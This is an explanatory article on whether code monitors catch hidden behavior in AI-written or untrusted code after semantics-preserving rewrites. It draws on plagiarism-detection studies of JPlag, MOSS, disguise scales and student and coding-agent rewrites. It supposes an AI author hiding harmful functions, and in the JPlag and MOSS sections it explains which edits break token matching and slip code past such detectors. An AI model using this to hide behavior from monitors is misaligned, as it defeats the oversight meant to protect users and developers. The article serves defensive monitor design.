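# Can code monitors catch hidden behavior after the code has been rewritten to do the same thing differently?

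## What a code monitor has to recognize

A code monitor is a program, a language model or a person that inspects code before anyone uses it and flags what looks harmful. Monitors matter most when the people running the code have little reason to trust its author, who may be an unknown contributor or an AI model. They look for hidden behavior, which is anything a program does that its stated purpose does not call for and that its author wants overlooked. For example, a payroll script might also send the staff list to an outside address. AI developers run automated monitors on what their own models write and do. OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

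Recognizing hidden behavior is difficult because the same behavior can be written in many ways. Programmers rename variables, split long functions and replace one kind of loop with another during routine maintenance, and someone with something to hide can make the same changes on purpose. University teachers have faced this problem for decades because students copy each other's programs and disguise them, so much of the measured evidence on disguised code comes from plagiarism detectors.

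### When two programs do the same thing

A semantics-preserving rewrite changes a program's text or structure but keeps its outputs and effects the same for every input. Let P(x) be everything that program P outputs and does to the outside world when it receives input x. Then P′ is a semantics-preserving rewrite of P if P′(x) = P(x) for all x. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) lets a rewrite change internal details but requires it to preserve what the program's clients (the people or other programs that use it) can observe, including whether a call ends normally or in an error.

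Some definitions of equivalence don't require the same output on every input. *EquiBench* (2025), a test of how well language models judge equivalence, requires it only for inputs that the problem description defines as valid. Christian Collberg and colleagues, who worked on rewriting software to make it hard to understand (obfuscation), require it only where the original program ends normally. Under their definition, which *Intellectual property protection using obfuscation* reproduces, if the original crashes or runs forever on some input, the rewrite may do anything on that input. That is reasonable for a company that wants to protect its product, but requiring the same output on every input is safer for a monitor, because hidden behavior can be triggered by malformed input as easily as by any other.

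Most work leaves running time out of the definition of behavior, though Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi (2026), in *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, count it as observable. The omission matters in cryptography, where programmers write code whose running time does not depend on the secret it handles. Compilers can silently undo this work while they optimize, as *Fun with flags How Compilers Break and Fix Constant Time Code* (2026) describes. Payer and Song (2015), in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, similarly found that standard optimizations with formal proofs of correctness can preserve a program's function while breaking a security guarantee. Whether a rewrite preserves behavior therefore depends on what counts as behavior, and whoever builds a monitor has to list what counts.

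A language model may change what code does when it rewrites it. Rule-based tools apply fixed changes that their designers chose because they preserve behavior. Maisch, Schmid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Same Same But Different* that GPT-4 gives no such guarantee, even when the prompt demands unchanged behavior. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) measured how often rewrites change behavior. They had six models simplify or speed up short Python programs, ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs, and counted a single mismatch as a failure. Of the 3,538 rewrites they could compare, 933 behaved differently, with rates between 19% and 35% depending on the model. The test suites that came with the programs missed about a fifth of these faulty rewrites.

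Newer models still often change what code does when they rewrite it. *FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gave six recent coding agents 60 tasks in which they had to make existing software faster without changing its behavior. Of 1,080 attempts, 774 passed hidden checks that the behavior was unchanged, with pass rates ranging from 57% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 80% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Edits within the same programming language passed in 86.5% of cases, but translations of whole packages into another language passed in only 32.6%. Because the agents were trying to improve speed, a request only to make code look different may well go wrong less often. Passing also doesn't prove that the behavior is unchanged, since tests show equal behavior only for the inputs they contain, as *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) notes of test suites in general.

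Rule-based tools have bugs too. Oliveira and colleagues examined 217 rewrites by Rope, a Python refactoring tool, meant to restructure code without changing what it does. They found 13 distinct faults that changed behavior. One program kept a list that converted every new element to a special word type. Rope removed the method that converted batches of elements because its body looked simple enough to copy into the places that called it. The program still ran without an error, but Python now used the ordinary list method, which added the elements unconverted.

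### Two different jobs

Plagiarism detection means deciding whether one program derives from another, known one. Parker and Hamblen (1989), whom Mirza and Joy quote, define a plagiarized program as one produced from another with a "small number of routine transformations". Deciding this is different from deciding whether two programs behave alike. Ebrahim and Joy (2026) stress in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* that a copy remains a copy even if the edits changed its behavior. *Detecting Disguised Plagiarism* (2017) likewise requires more than the same functionality; the programs must achieve it "with the same logic".

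A code monitor has to recognize something narrower than equal behavior. All correct answers to a programming assignment do the same thing, so a plagiarism detector that flagged equal behavior would flag every correct answer. *Criminal Minds* (Maisch, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) collected ten programs for the same board game from teaching assistants, and all ten passed every functional test. JPlag, a widely used plagiarism detector, gave no two of them a similarity score above 26%, where the score is the percentage of the two programs that the detector finds to match. Code written independently can also be identical. *On Plagiarism and Software Plagiarism* (Folea and Slusanschi, 2026) retells a story from Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, in which he and Dennis Ritchie, who created Unix, independently wrote the same 20 lines of assembly language, identical to the last character.

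A code monitor often has only a program and a statement of its purpose, with no original to compare against. It must decide whether the program does something forbidden, and no procedure can decide this for every program. A monitor does the same work as a plagiarism detector only when it checks whether new code derives from a program in a collection of known harmful ones.

Evidence from plagiarism detection is still relevant to monitoring code without an original to compare it against, because both tasks depend on how the detector represents a program. If a rewrite changes the token sequence, any monitor that reads token sequences receives different input, whatever it is searching for. Studies of how students disguise copied code are the best available record of which changes affect which representations.

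The similarity scores transfer much less well. A copied assignment matches its source along most of its length, whereas hidden behavior may occupy three lines in a thousand and barely change the score. A student also needs the whole program to keep working to earn a grade, while someone hiding a harmful function needs that function to keep working and the rest to look plausible.

Plagiarism detectors are more robust when they ignore names and values, because students change those first, but a code monitor that ignores them can miss harmful behavior. Two scripts can have identical structure and differ only in the address they send a file to, yet one may be harmful and the other harmless. *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020) notes that fragments of duplicated code with the same structure and different names can differ completely in meaning.

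### One program in four forms

The example program below, from Maisch and colleagues, takes a number n. For each whole number from 0 to n − 1, it calculates the square root, adds 1 and prints the result.

```
printRoots(int n) {
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        double d = sqrt(i);
        d++;
        println(d);
    }
}
```

This is the program as text. Nothing is missing, and for that reason every change of spacing or naming produces a different text.

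A token sequence reduces the program to an ordered list of element types. For this program it has eleven entries:

> method start, variable, loop start, variable, assign, variable, apply, assign, apply, loop end, method end

The three variables are n, i and d, "assign" stands for i++ and d++, and "apply" stands for the calls to sqrt and println. The order of the elements remains, but layout, comments, names, data types and values are gone. The identity of the functions is also lost, so a call that computes a square root and a call that deletes a file would both appear as "apply".

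A syntax tree records how the parts of the program nest inside each other.

```
method printRoots
  parameter: int n
  for loop
    start: int i = 0
    condition: i < n
    step: i++
    body
      double d = sqrt(i)
      d++
      println(d)
```

The syntax tree leaves out layout and comments. It keeps names and values as labels, though a detector may strip them before comparing two trees. Changing the kind of loop or the order of the statements changes the tree's shape.

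A program dependence graph shows which statements depend on which others, for data or for whether they run at all. Written out as a table, the graph for the example looks like this:

| Statement | Gets data from | Runs only if |
|---|---|---|
| i = 0 | nothing | the method runs |
| i < n | n, i = 0, i++ | the method runs; again after each round |
| d = sqrt(i) | i = 0, i++ | i < n holds |
| d++ | d = sqrt(i) | i < n holds |
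| println(d) | d++ | i < n holds |
| i++ | i = 0, i++ | i < n holds |

The graph leaves out the order of statements that do not depend on each other and the kind of loop. A while loop with the same counter would give the same six rows. Dead code, meaning statements that have no effect on what the program does, is easy to spot because no output draws data from its rows. The graph still depends on how a programmer divides the work among statements. For example, merging d++ into the print statement removes a row. Some newer tools use a code property graph, which combines the syntax tree, the order of evaluation and the dependences.

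Most of the evidence is about tools that compare tokens. In *Evaluating the robustness of source code plagiarism detection tools*, Cheers, Lin and Smith (2021) found six plagiarism detectors that other researchers could still obtain and run. Four compared tokens, one compared text, and one did both. They found no available tool that compared trees, dependence graphs or running behavior, so they wrote simple ones to include in the comparison.

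### A scale of disguises

In 1987 J. A. W. Faidhi and S. K. Robinson proposed a scale of disguises for copied programs, which researchers still use. Oscar Karnalim later extended it, partly by adding an intermediate level for changes to packages, the folders Java programmers use to organize their code. Each level includes the changes from the levels below it. The first two columns come from the account in *Criminal Minds*. The third follows from what each of the four forms discards, and covers only the changes that the level adds.

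| Level | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing (verbatim copy) | Text, tokens, tree and graph |
| 1 | Comments and layout | Tokens, tree and graph |
| 2 | Names of variables, methods and classes | Tokens; the shape of tree and graph |
| 2.5 | Package names and structure, import statements | Tokens, tree and graph inside each method |
| 3 | Place, order, visibility and starting values of declarations; unused variables | Mostly the graph of the statements that affect the output |
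| 4 | Division into methods; unused methods | None of the four as a whole; dependences, if the graph follows calls between methods |
| 5 | Loop types, operators, data types and order of operations inside methods | The graph, if only the loop type or the order of independent statements changes |
| 6 | Decision logic: new branches, shifted loop limits, recursion in place of loops | None of the four; outputs and effects, if the rewrite preserves them |

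Some changes on the scale do not preserve behavior. *The Effectiveness of Low-Level Structure-based Approach Toward Source Code Plagiarism Level Taxonomy* (Karnalim and Budi, 2018) reports two kinds of replacement among real student cases at level 5. Replacing a for loop with a while loop always preserves behavior. Replacing a while loop with a do-while loop preserves it only sometimes, because a do-while loop runs its body once before testing the condition. In the square-root program, a do-while loop would make no difference for any n of 1 or more, but for n = 0 it would print a line where the original prints nothing. A teacher can ignore that difference, but a monitor cannot, because hidden behavior can consist of a difference on a single rare input.

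Researchers also draw the boundaries between levels differently. Maisch and colleagues put unused variables at level 3, while Mirza and Joy list redundant statements and variables under level 4, so results by level are only roughly comparable across studies. Researchers who study duplicated code in large software projects use another scale, with four clone types. According to the survey of clone detection, type 1 clones can differ in layout and comments, type 2 clones can also differ in names and values, and type 3 clones can also differ in individual statements. Type 4 clones do the same or a similar job with dissimilar syntax, but researchers disagree about how similar the job must be, for instance whether two different sorting algorithms qualify.

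*Academic Source Code Plagiarism Detection by Measuring Program Behavioural Similarity* (2021) warns that a higher level does not imply more effort or a larger drop in similarity. On average, though, detection gets worse as the level rises. Ebrahim and Joy measured how often JPlag scores a randomly chosen copied pair above a randomly chosen unrelated one, where guessing would give 0.5. JPlag reached 0.993 at level 1, 0.739 at level 4 and 0.514 at level 6. The last number probably exaggerates the effect of the level, since nearly half of the level-6 pairs came from a set of short beginners' programs on which JPlag reached only 0.557 across all levels. A level also records only the deepest change in a program, not how much of the program changed. Of the 26 students who logged their edits for Maisch and colleagues, 16 reported at least one change at level 6, yet the median similarity between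 copy and original was still 79% at one university and 70% at the other.

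## Comparing programs by their token sequences

According to Maisch and colleagues, JPlag and MOSS are the detectors teachers use most. Both reduce programs to tokens and look for runs of tokens that two programs share, ignoring runs shorter than a set length. This limit keeps them from reporting coincidences, since unrelated programs share many short runs, but it can also make them miss a copy in which a human reader would still recognize every statement.

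### How JPlag computes a score

JPlag first parses each program and converts it to a sequence of tokens. Its designers chose tokens for the parts of a program that are hard to change without rethinking it. In *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag*, Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen explain that they use a token for "method start" but not for "opening brace", because a brace can begin almost anything and would match by chance. In *Adding New Languages*, a guide for people who extend JPlag, the developers say their advice on selecting tokens is based on experience and intuition. The exact choice of tokens may not matter much, because results changed little when Prechelt and colleagues tried a much smaller and a much larger set.

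To compare two token sequences A and B, JPlag uses an algorithm by Michael Wise called greedy string tiling:

1. Find the longest run of unmarked tokens that occurs in both sequences. If several runs tie and do not overlap, take them all.
2. Mark the tokens of these runs in both sequences, so that no later match can use them again.
3. Repeat until no shared run of unmarked tokens reaches the minimum match length M.

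The similarity score is 2c / (|A| + |B|), where c is the number of matched tokens in each sequence and |A| and |B| are the lengths of the sequences. Two identical sequences of 11 tokens score 22/22, or 100%.

The matched runs don't have to come in the same order in both programs. Wise writes in *YAP3* that the algorithm came from the observation that students shuffle independent pieces of code. If a student moves whole methods around, each method still matches its original, and the score hardly falls as long as the moved pieces are at least M tokens long.

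### Two edits to one short program

The square-root program from the previous section shows which changes tiling tolerates. Its token sequence is below, with each type of token numbered: 1 is method start, 2 variable, 3 loop start, 4 assign, 5 apply, 6 loop end and 7 method end. Tokens leave out names, comments and layout, so a copy still scores 100% if only these differ.

Maisch and colleagues make two structural changes instead. They replace the for loop with a while loop, which moves the declaration of i in front of the loop and i++ to the end of the loop's body. They also merge d++ into the print statement. The program still prints the same numbers.

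```
printRoots(int n) {
    int i = 0;
    while (i < n) {
        double d = sqrt(i);
        println(++d);
        i++;
    }
}

original:  1 2 3 2 4 2 5 4 5 6 7
variant:   1 2 2 3 2 5 5 4 4 6 7
```

The variant consists of the same eleven tokens in a different order. The longest run that the two sequences share is 2 3 2 (variable, loop start, variable). Once JPlag has marked it, the longest runs left are 5 4 and 6 7, and after those only single tokens remain. The score therefore depends on M:

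| Minimum match length | Runs that count | Tokens covered | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 3 2, 5 4, 6 7 and four single tokens | 11 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 3 2, 5 4, 6 7 | 7 | 64% |
| 3 | 2 3 2 | 3 | 27% |
| 4 | none | 0 | 0% |

Maisch and colleagues mistakenly give the score as 0% for a minimum match length of 3. They line the two programs up from the top and find four shared runs of two tokens each (1 2, 3 2, 5 4 and 6 7). They miss the run 2 3 2, which starts at the variant's second variable and is long enough to count because JPlag accepts matches of exactly the minimum length. Their conclusion holds for a minimum of 4.

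Their four pairs also show that tiling can match fewer tokens than possible. The pairs cover 8 tokens, one more than tiling finds with a minimum run length of 2, because tiling takes the longest run first, which uses up tokens that two of the pairs need. Prechelt and colleagues accept such losses because searching for the best possible cover would take too long.

Either edit alone lowers the score much less. If only the print statement changes, the programs still share a run of seven tokens and score 64% with a minimum run length of 4. If only the loop changes, they share a run of four and score 36%. The two edits interrupt the sequence in different places, so together they leave no shared run longer than three.

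Disguising a longer program works the same way but takes more edits. By default, JPlag ignores runs of fewer than nine matching tokens, so a copied program scores zero only if edits interrupt it at least once in every nine tokens. A 900-token program would need about 100 interruptions. Prechelt and colleagues concluded in 2002 that JPlag was very hard to deceive, largely because few students would find enough suitable edits and have the patience to make them all. In *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, Sağlam and Schmid (2025) consider that assumption broken because automated rewriting takes neither time nor skill.

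The assumption was never much help to a code monitor, because four well-placed interruptions are enough to keep any part of a harmful 40-token function from counting as a match, and its author doesn't have to change the rest of the program.

### What a shorter minimum match length costs

Lowering M raises the disguised copy's score, as the table shows, but it also raises the scores of unrelated programs. The following method prints the sum of the whole numbers below n. It has a different purpose from the square-root program and was not copied from it.

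```
printTotal(int n) {
    int s = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        s += i;
    }
    println(s);
}

tokens:  1 2 2 3 2 4 4 6 5 7
```

The unrelated program shares the run 2 3 2 4 with the original square-root program because both contain an ordinary counting loop. The next table compares its similarity score with the disguised copy's score. The last column gives the separation, which is the median score of copied pairs minus the median score of unrelated pairs, in percentage points. Here there is only one pair of each kind, so the separation is the difference between the two scores.

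| Minimum match length | Disguised copy | Unrelated program | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 95% | 5 |
| 2 | 64% | 38% | 26 |
| 3 | 27% | 38% | −11 |
| 4 | 0% | 38% | −38 |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The copy scores clearly higher than the other program only when the minimum is 2. At 3 or 4, a teacher who trusted the scores would suspect the wrong student. At 1, both programs look like copies, because the score then depends only on how many tokens of each type a program contains. Several detectors of the 1970s and 1980s compared programs by such counts, and Prechelt and colleagues describe them as either easy to fool or prone to false alarms.

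Real programs are much longer than these, and chance runs of nine tokens are much rarer than chance runs of four. Prechelt and colleagues tried twelve minimum match lengths between 3 and 40 on sets of student programs. Short minimums caused more false alarms through chance matches, while long ones missed copied passages. They call any fixed value a compromise, though a moderately bad choice made little difference to their results. Their default was 9, and in 2025 JPlag's developers still told people writing new language modules to keep it unless the module required something else. Users can change the value, and JPlag's introductory page, *Detecting Software Plagiarism*, warns that a smaller one makes the comparison more sensitive but may lead to more false alarms.

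It isn't clear that a minimum match length of 9 tokens would suit a monitor. Prechelt and colleagues chose it for exercises that averaged between 43 and 263 lines, within single courses. A monitor that compares every new program with a large library of harmful code is likely to find many more coincidental matches. A longer minimum would reduce these, but it could also miss the small functions the monitor is meant to find.

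### How MOSS finds shared runs

MOSS has run as an internet service since 1997. Its main difference from JPlag is that it builds an index, much as a search engine does, and looks each program up in it instead of comparing every pair of programs. A class of 50 students makes 1,225 pairs, and the number grows with the square of the class size.

*Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes how MOSS selects what goes into the index. MOSS first removes features that should not matter, such as spacing, and reduces the program to a standard sequence, which Cheers and colleagues describe as a sequence of tokens. It then takes every run of k consecutive tokens, including overlapping runs, and converts each into a number called a hash. Two runs always have the same hash if they are identical and almost never if they differ.

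An index of all these hashes would be larger than the programs themselves, so MOSS keeps only some of them. It moves a window of w hashes along the sequence and keeps the smallest hash in each window, or the rightmost one if there is a tie. This method is called winnowing, and the hashes it keeps are the program's fingerprints. Neighboring windows often have the same smallest hash, so on random data MOSS keeps only about 2/(w + 1) of all hashes.

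The square-root programs can illustrate this with k = 2 and w = 2. A simple hash of two tokens is the two-digit number they form, so "method start, variable" becomes 12.

```
original
  hashes:        12 23 32 24 42 25 54 45 56 67
  fingerprints:  12 23 24 25 45 56

variant
  hashes:        12 22 23 32 25 55 54 44 46 67
  fingerprints:  12 22 23 25 54 44 46
```

The programs share the fingerprints 12, 23 and 25. Winnowing was guaranteed to select 23 in both programs because both contain the run 2 3 2. The hashes in that run, 23 and 32, fill one window, and winnowing always selects the smaller hash in a window as a fingerprint.

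A run of w + k − 1 tokens contains exactly w hashes, which fill one window. If two programs share such a run, they share that window, and because the selection depends only on the window's contents, they also share a fingerprint. Winnowing therefore detects every shared run of at least w + k − 1 tokens, which is 3 in this example, and never reports one shorter than k. Shared runs of at least k but fewer than w + k − 1 tokens may or may not be detected. Here, both programs contain the runs 1 2, 2 5, 5 4 and 6 7, but only 1 2 and 2 5 left a common fingerprint.

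Older methods had no such guarantee. A common one kept every hash divisible by some number p. Schleimer and colleagues calculate that, for large windows and with the same share of hashes kept, this method would miss about 13.5% of the runs that winnowing is certain to catch. When they tried it on 500,000 web pages, they found a stretch of more than 29,900 characters with no fingerprints. A monitor that used this method would have unplanned gaps where it could not detect a match.

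The guarantee covers only shared runs that are long enough, however, and a copy may not contain any. Schleimer and colleagues report that every missed match they had seen in years of service came from a programming bug or a user's misunderstanding. By a missed match they mean a shared run that MOSS should have found. MOSS won't detect a copy that edits have cut into pieces shorter than k, but this doesn't count as a missed match under their definition.

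Like JPlag, MOSS is unaffected by renaming. An early version checked whether one set of names corresponded consistently to another, but Schleimer and colleagues found that they got equally good results by replacing all names with a single constant and raising k by 1. They also report that, in informal trials, most matches at some value of k were real copying, while a slightly smaller value produced many obvious false alarms.

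Prechelt and colleagues, who had developed JPlag, ran it and MOSS on the same student programs. MOSS did about as well as JPlag on most of them, but in a set of very short programs it found no more than a third of the copied pairs, however low they set the threshold. They could not explain the difference because nobody had yet published how MOSS worked.

The index is still a strong reason to use the MOSS approach for checking new code against a library of known harmful programs. JPlag has to tile the new program against every entry in the library, while MOSS looks up a few of the program's fingerprints and examines only the entries that share some of them.

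### From a score to a decision

Both detectors are meant to leave the final judgment to the teacher. JPlag shows the distribution of all scores, a list of the highest-scoring pairs, and the matching passages of a pair side by side. MOSS lists the pairs with the most matching fingerprints first. MOSS's own page, *A System for Detecting Software Similarity*, calls it a misuse to rely on the scores alone, because the program cannot determine why two pieces of code are similar. Students may have started from the same code supplied by their teacher, which both tools can exclude if given a copy, or the exercise may leave little room for different solutions.

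Researchers disagree about whether a fixed threshold could replace this review. Prechelt and colleagues found that flagging every pair above 50% gave about the best results on their real student programs. This threshold made no mistakes on three of the four sets. On the fourth, where programs averaged 43 lines, it caught four of six copied pairs and raised seven false alarms. Sağlam and Schmid reject fixed thresholds for judging detectors because typical scores differ between sets of programs and researchers can pick the threshold that favors their own tool.

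The older study's figures give them some support. For a set of programs for a simple graphical game, any similarity threshold between 44% and 56% separated the real copies from the rest. Prechelt and colleagues then asked volunteers to disguise programs from that set. For those copies the threshold had to lie between 22% and 43%, so no single value was perfect for both, even though the assignment was the same. One volunteer disguised a program so well that it scored only 8% to 16% against the other versions of the same original, so no threshold in that range caught it.

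Sağlam and Schmid prefer to measure separation because it shows how far copies stand out from unrelated programs without requiring a threshold. It also reveals the problem in the table above, where changing M moves the scores of copies and unrelated programs together. But separation compares medians, so the one well-disguised program among the games would barely have affected it. That is acceptable for comparing two detectors, but an attacker needs only one program to get through, so judging a monitor also requires looking at the lowest scores among the copies and at other measures of robustness.

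A ranking also requires other scores for comparison. In a class, hundreds of unrelated pairs show what score is ordinary for that assignment. A monitor that receives one new program has no such baseline unless its builders first score many harmless programs.

They would also have to change the formula, because a short harmful function barely affects the score of a long program. If a 2,000-token program contains an unaltered copy of a known 40-token function, JPlag's score is 80/2,040, or about 4%. Dividing the matched tokens by the length of the known function alone would give 100%. A monitor that searches for known harmful code needs to measure containment, which is how much of one document occurs inside another, rather than resemblance, which is how alike the two are overall. Schleimer and colleagues credit this distinction to the computer scientist Andrei Broder.

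## How well student disguises work

Plagiarism detection has long relied on the assumption that disguising a copied program well enough to escape detection takes a student at least as much time or skill as honest work, since a long program needs many edits. *Mossad* (Devore-McDonald and Berger, 2020) quotes Mike Joy, co-author of the detector Sherlock, as saying that students who can copy without detection "can program to a good standard already".

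### Thirty-five disguised copies of a game

In *Criminal Minds*, Maisch and colleagues asked first-year computer science students to disguise a Java program during supervised sessions at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany and KTH in Stockholm. The scenario was that a student is about to miss a deadline, gets a working solution from a friend and knows that the course uses a plagiarism detector. Each participant received one of five programs for the game Dots and Boxes, between 339 and 382 lines long, and had to make it unrecognizable without breaking it. Functional tests ran on every version they submitted. One group could use any method, while the other was told to use language models, though not exclusively.

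Most of the 35 resulting programs were still easy to recognize. Their median similarity to the original was 79% at KIT and 70% at KTH. Independently written versions scored at most 26% against each other, and only three of the disguised copies fell below that, so sorting all pairs by score would have put nearly every copy at the top of the list.

Programs with lower similarity scores often no longer worked fully. Twenty-one participants kept their program almost fully functional, but 18 programs that passed every test were still more than 75% similar to the original. At KTH, the three least similar programs passed only basic tests. Only one participant in the whole experiment produced a program that was both correct and dissimilar.

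The students' logs help explain the high scores. Twenty-six students recorded what they changed, and 62 of the 213 changes were renamings. Many others affected only comments, and neither kind lowers JPlag's score. Most students also made some structural changes, but it is hard to restructure a whole program in limited time without breaking it. The student whose disguise worked best restructured the code throughout and chose each step deliberately, which Maisch and colleagues take as a sign of considerable knowledge and skill.

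Language models did not make up for missing skill. They appear in 15 of the 26 logs, including 6 of 12 from the group that was free to choose its methods. Most of these students used ChatGPT. Students generally rated the tools very useful, but the generated code was often faulty or broke the course's rules. Some of the least similar programs contained changes made by a language model. Maisch and colleagues did not examine what each prompt changed, so the experiment can't show how much the models contributed. They suspect that broad requests such as "change everything" produced only small changes.

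Students spent between 15 minutes and three hours on the task. Three lowered their programs' similarity scores to between 51% and 67% within half an hour, but every program that scored below 50% took at least an hour. Extra time didn't reliably lower the score, and students who reached the same score had often spent very different amounts of time.

The experiment was small, used a single task and relied on volunteers, who were better than average. At KIT they had earned 57 of 80 points in their course, compared with 48 for all active students. At KTH the two most advanced groups made up 56% of the participants but only 30% of the course. Average students would probably have done worse. But nobody's degree was at stake, and a student who feared expulsion might have worked harder. At KTH, technical problems delayed submissions and students did not know the testing system, which may explain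 some of the broken programs.

### Eleven detectors and fourteen disguises

Maisch and colleagues measured similarity only with JPlag. Cheers and colleagues compared 11 detectors (five existing tools and six simple ones of their own) to find out how much the results depend on how a detector represents a program. They left out MOSS because it often stopped responding when given large sets of programs.

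The researchers started with 575 student programs averaging 336 statements each. They used software to apply 14 kinds of disguise that earlier studies had reported among students. Wherever a program allowed a change, the software made it with a set probability, from 10% to 100%. The researchers created five variants of every program at each probability and measured their average similarity to the original.

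The table shows which disguises clearly lowered the scores when the software applied only one kind at a time.

| Representation | Detectors | Disguises that clearly lowered the score |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Sherlock-Sydney, two simple tools | All 14 |
| Text and tokens | Sherlock-Warwick | All 14, but less than with text alone |
| Tokens | JPlag, Plaggie, Sim, two simple tools | Four to six per tool, mainly changes to the order of elements, the kind of loop or the division into statements |
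| Syntax tree | One simple tool | Five, with an especially large drop when methods and fields changed places |
| Program dependence graph | One simple tool | Four: renaming, splitting declarations, changing the kind of loop and, to a lesser degree, reordering statements |

The other disguises left the average similarity score at about 96% for the detectors that did not rely on text. The score therefore falls when a change affects the representation a detector compares, and it depends little on how different the program looks to a human reader.

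The tree tool's weakness comes from how it calculates similarity. It counts the edits d needed to turn one tree into the other and scores the pair as 1 − d / max(|a|, |b|), where |a| and |b| are the sizes of the trees. If the larger tree has 100 nodes and d is 30, the score is 70%. Moving a long method requires many edits, which lowers the score even if nothing inside the method changes. Greedy string tiling is less affected by such moves.

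The graph tool's results are harder to interpret. Renaming should not affect a dependence graph, and Cheers and colleagues attribute the drop to their tool's rough method of matching graphs. The software also shuffled statements without checking whether they depended on each other. Some variants therefore behaved differently from the original, and a graph detector should pick up that difference.

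Differences between the representations also depended on how many disguises the software combined. When it applied the five that most damaged token and tree comparison at full intensity (wherever possible), the graph tool gave the highest scores, about 10 points above JPlag. At lower intensities, JPlag did better. With all 14 disguises at full intensity, an average of 212 changes per program, no detector averaged more than about 60%. The graph tool also took about 3 seconds per pair of programs, about 42 times as long as JPlag, which is a drawback when checking new code against a large library.

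Cheers and colleagues also inserted unrelated code into the programs. An average of 190 extra statements made a program 56% longer and lowered JPlag's score by about 20 points. The added length alone explains this drop. If JPlag still matched all 336 original statements, its formula would give 672 / (672 + 190), or 78%. A containment measure, which calculates how much of the original appears in the copy, would have stayed close to 100%. Single statements scattered among the existing ones lowered most detectors' scores more because they also interrupted matches. At the highest setting, the added length alone would have left scores around 80%, but most detectors gave between 40% and 60%. JPlag and Sim gave about 75%.

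These figures measure only how high the copies' scores stay after disguise, not how far they are from the scores of unrelated programs. The graph tool's 10-point lead would not help it pick out copies if it also scored unrelated programs 10 points higher, and Cheers and colleagues left that comparison to later work. The disguises were also artificial, and some variants may not compile.

### Does a disguise cost more than honest work?

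Disguising a program thoroughly by hand takes many edits. In the experiment by Cheers and colleagues, an average of 80 changes from all 14 kinds generally left scores high enough to raise suspicion. Most detectors' scores fell below 70% only at about 121 changes, or more than one for every three statements. A student would have to make all of these changes without breaking the program.

Students who know how detectors work need fewer edits to disguise their code. When the software used only the five most damaging disguises, 89 changes per program lowered the token-based scores much more than 93 changes from randomly chosen disguises did. A student without this knowledge will waste effort on changes that have no effect, as many students did in *Criminal Minds*.

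Maisch and colleagues did not measure how long their students would have needed to write the game themselves, so it's unclear whether a disguise takes more time than honest work. Most first-year students would probably need more than three hours to write about 350 lines of working Java. If so, the one successful disguise took less time than honest work, and the other participants failed mainly because they lacked skill.

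In a smaller experiment, described in *Plagiarism and AI Assistance Misuse in Web Programming*, Karnalim, Handoyo and colleagues (2023) timed 16 tutors and strong students as they built a small website and later copied and disguised someone else's. Copying took about 20% as long as building and earned comparable marks. The comparison somewhat favors copying, because the participants had already solved the same task with ChatGPT's help. They also disguised their copies mainly by changing colors and names, and only one reported reordering code. Karnalim and colleagues did not run a detector on the copies, but token comparison would have ignored most of the renaming. Superficial disguises therefore take little time, but they are also the ones existing detectors handle best.

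Researchers have studied the more demanding disguises much less than the easy ones. *Source-code Similarity Detection and Detection Tools Used in Academia* (Novak, Joy and Kermek, 2019) reviews 150 papers and orders 16 methods of disguise roughly by the effort they take, which mostly matches how hard they are to detect. Renaming and reordering each appear in more than 60 papers, while each method that changes a program's logic appears in fewer than ten. Novak and colleagues think that researchers avoid these methods because they are hard to detect, and that students may well use them. People building monitors therefore have the least evidence about the disguises a skilled author would choose.

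The effort assumption was reasonable for students with little skill who worked by hand, though more because disguising code takes skill than because it takes time. Devore-McDonald and Berger showed in 2020 that automation removes this obstacle.

### What carries over to an AI author

The findings about representations apply to any author, since a reordering that breaks up a token match does so whether a student or a language model made it. But the similarity scores in *Criminal Minds* also reflect what first-year students could manage in a few hours, so they are a poor guide to what an author with more skill and time could do.

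Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, measured what coding agents can do. They gave agents the source code of open-source Python projects and asked for a rewrite. No prompt told the agents to hide the copying. On one project of 5,787 lines, five agents each produced three kinds of rewrite:

| Requested rewrite | Median time for rewriting | Median similarity (JPlag) |
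|---|---|---|
| New names, same file layout | 9 minutes | 64% |
| Different programming style within the same files | 30 minutes | 51% |
| New architecture | 38 minutes | 22% |

All 15 rewrites passed the researchers' tests after the agents repaired their own mistakes, which took a median of 15 more minutes. Deeper rewrites took longer, but the agents still finished most of them within an hour. The pattern of scores varied by agent. One scored 22% or less on all three kinds of rewrite, and another scored highest when asked for a new architecture, because it left files from the original in place.

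Moumoula and colleagues then had three agents each rewrite six projects three times with a new architecture. The median similarity of these 54 rewrites was 12.6%. Thirty-four scored below 25% and passed the tests, whereas only one of the 35 students produced a program that was both dissimilar and correct. The comparison is rough because the programs, languages and instructions differed. The agents' tests also ran only 20% to 58% of the lines in the original projects, so some rewrites may have contained undetected errors. The agents used models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and stronger models may do better.

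The need to keep the code working still limits an AI author, but less than it limited the students. Eight of the 54 rewrites failed the tests, six of them on one speech-generation project.

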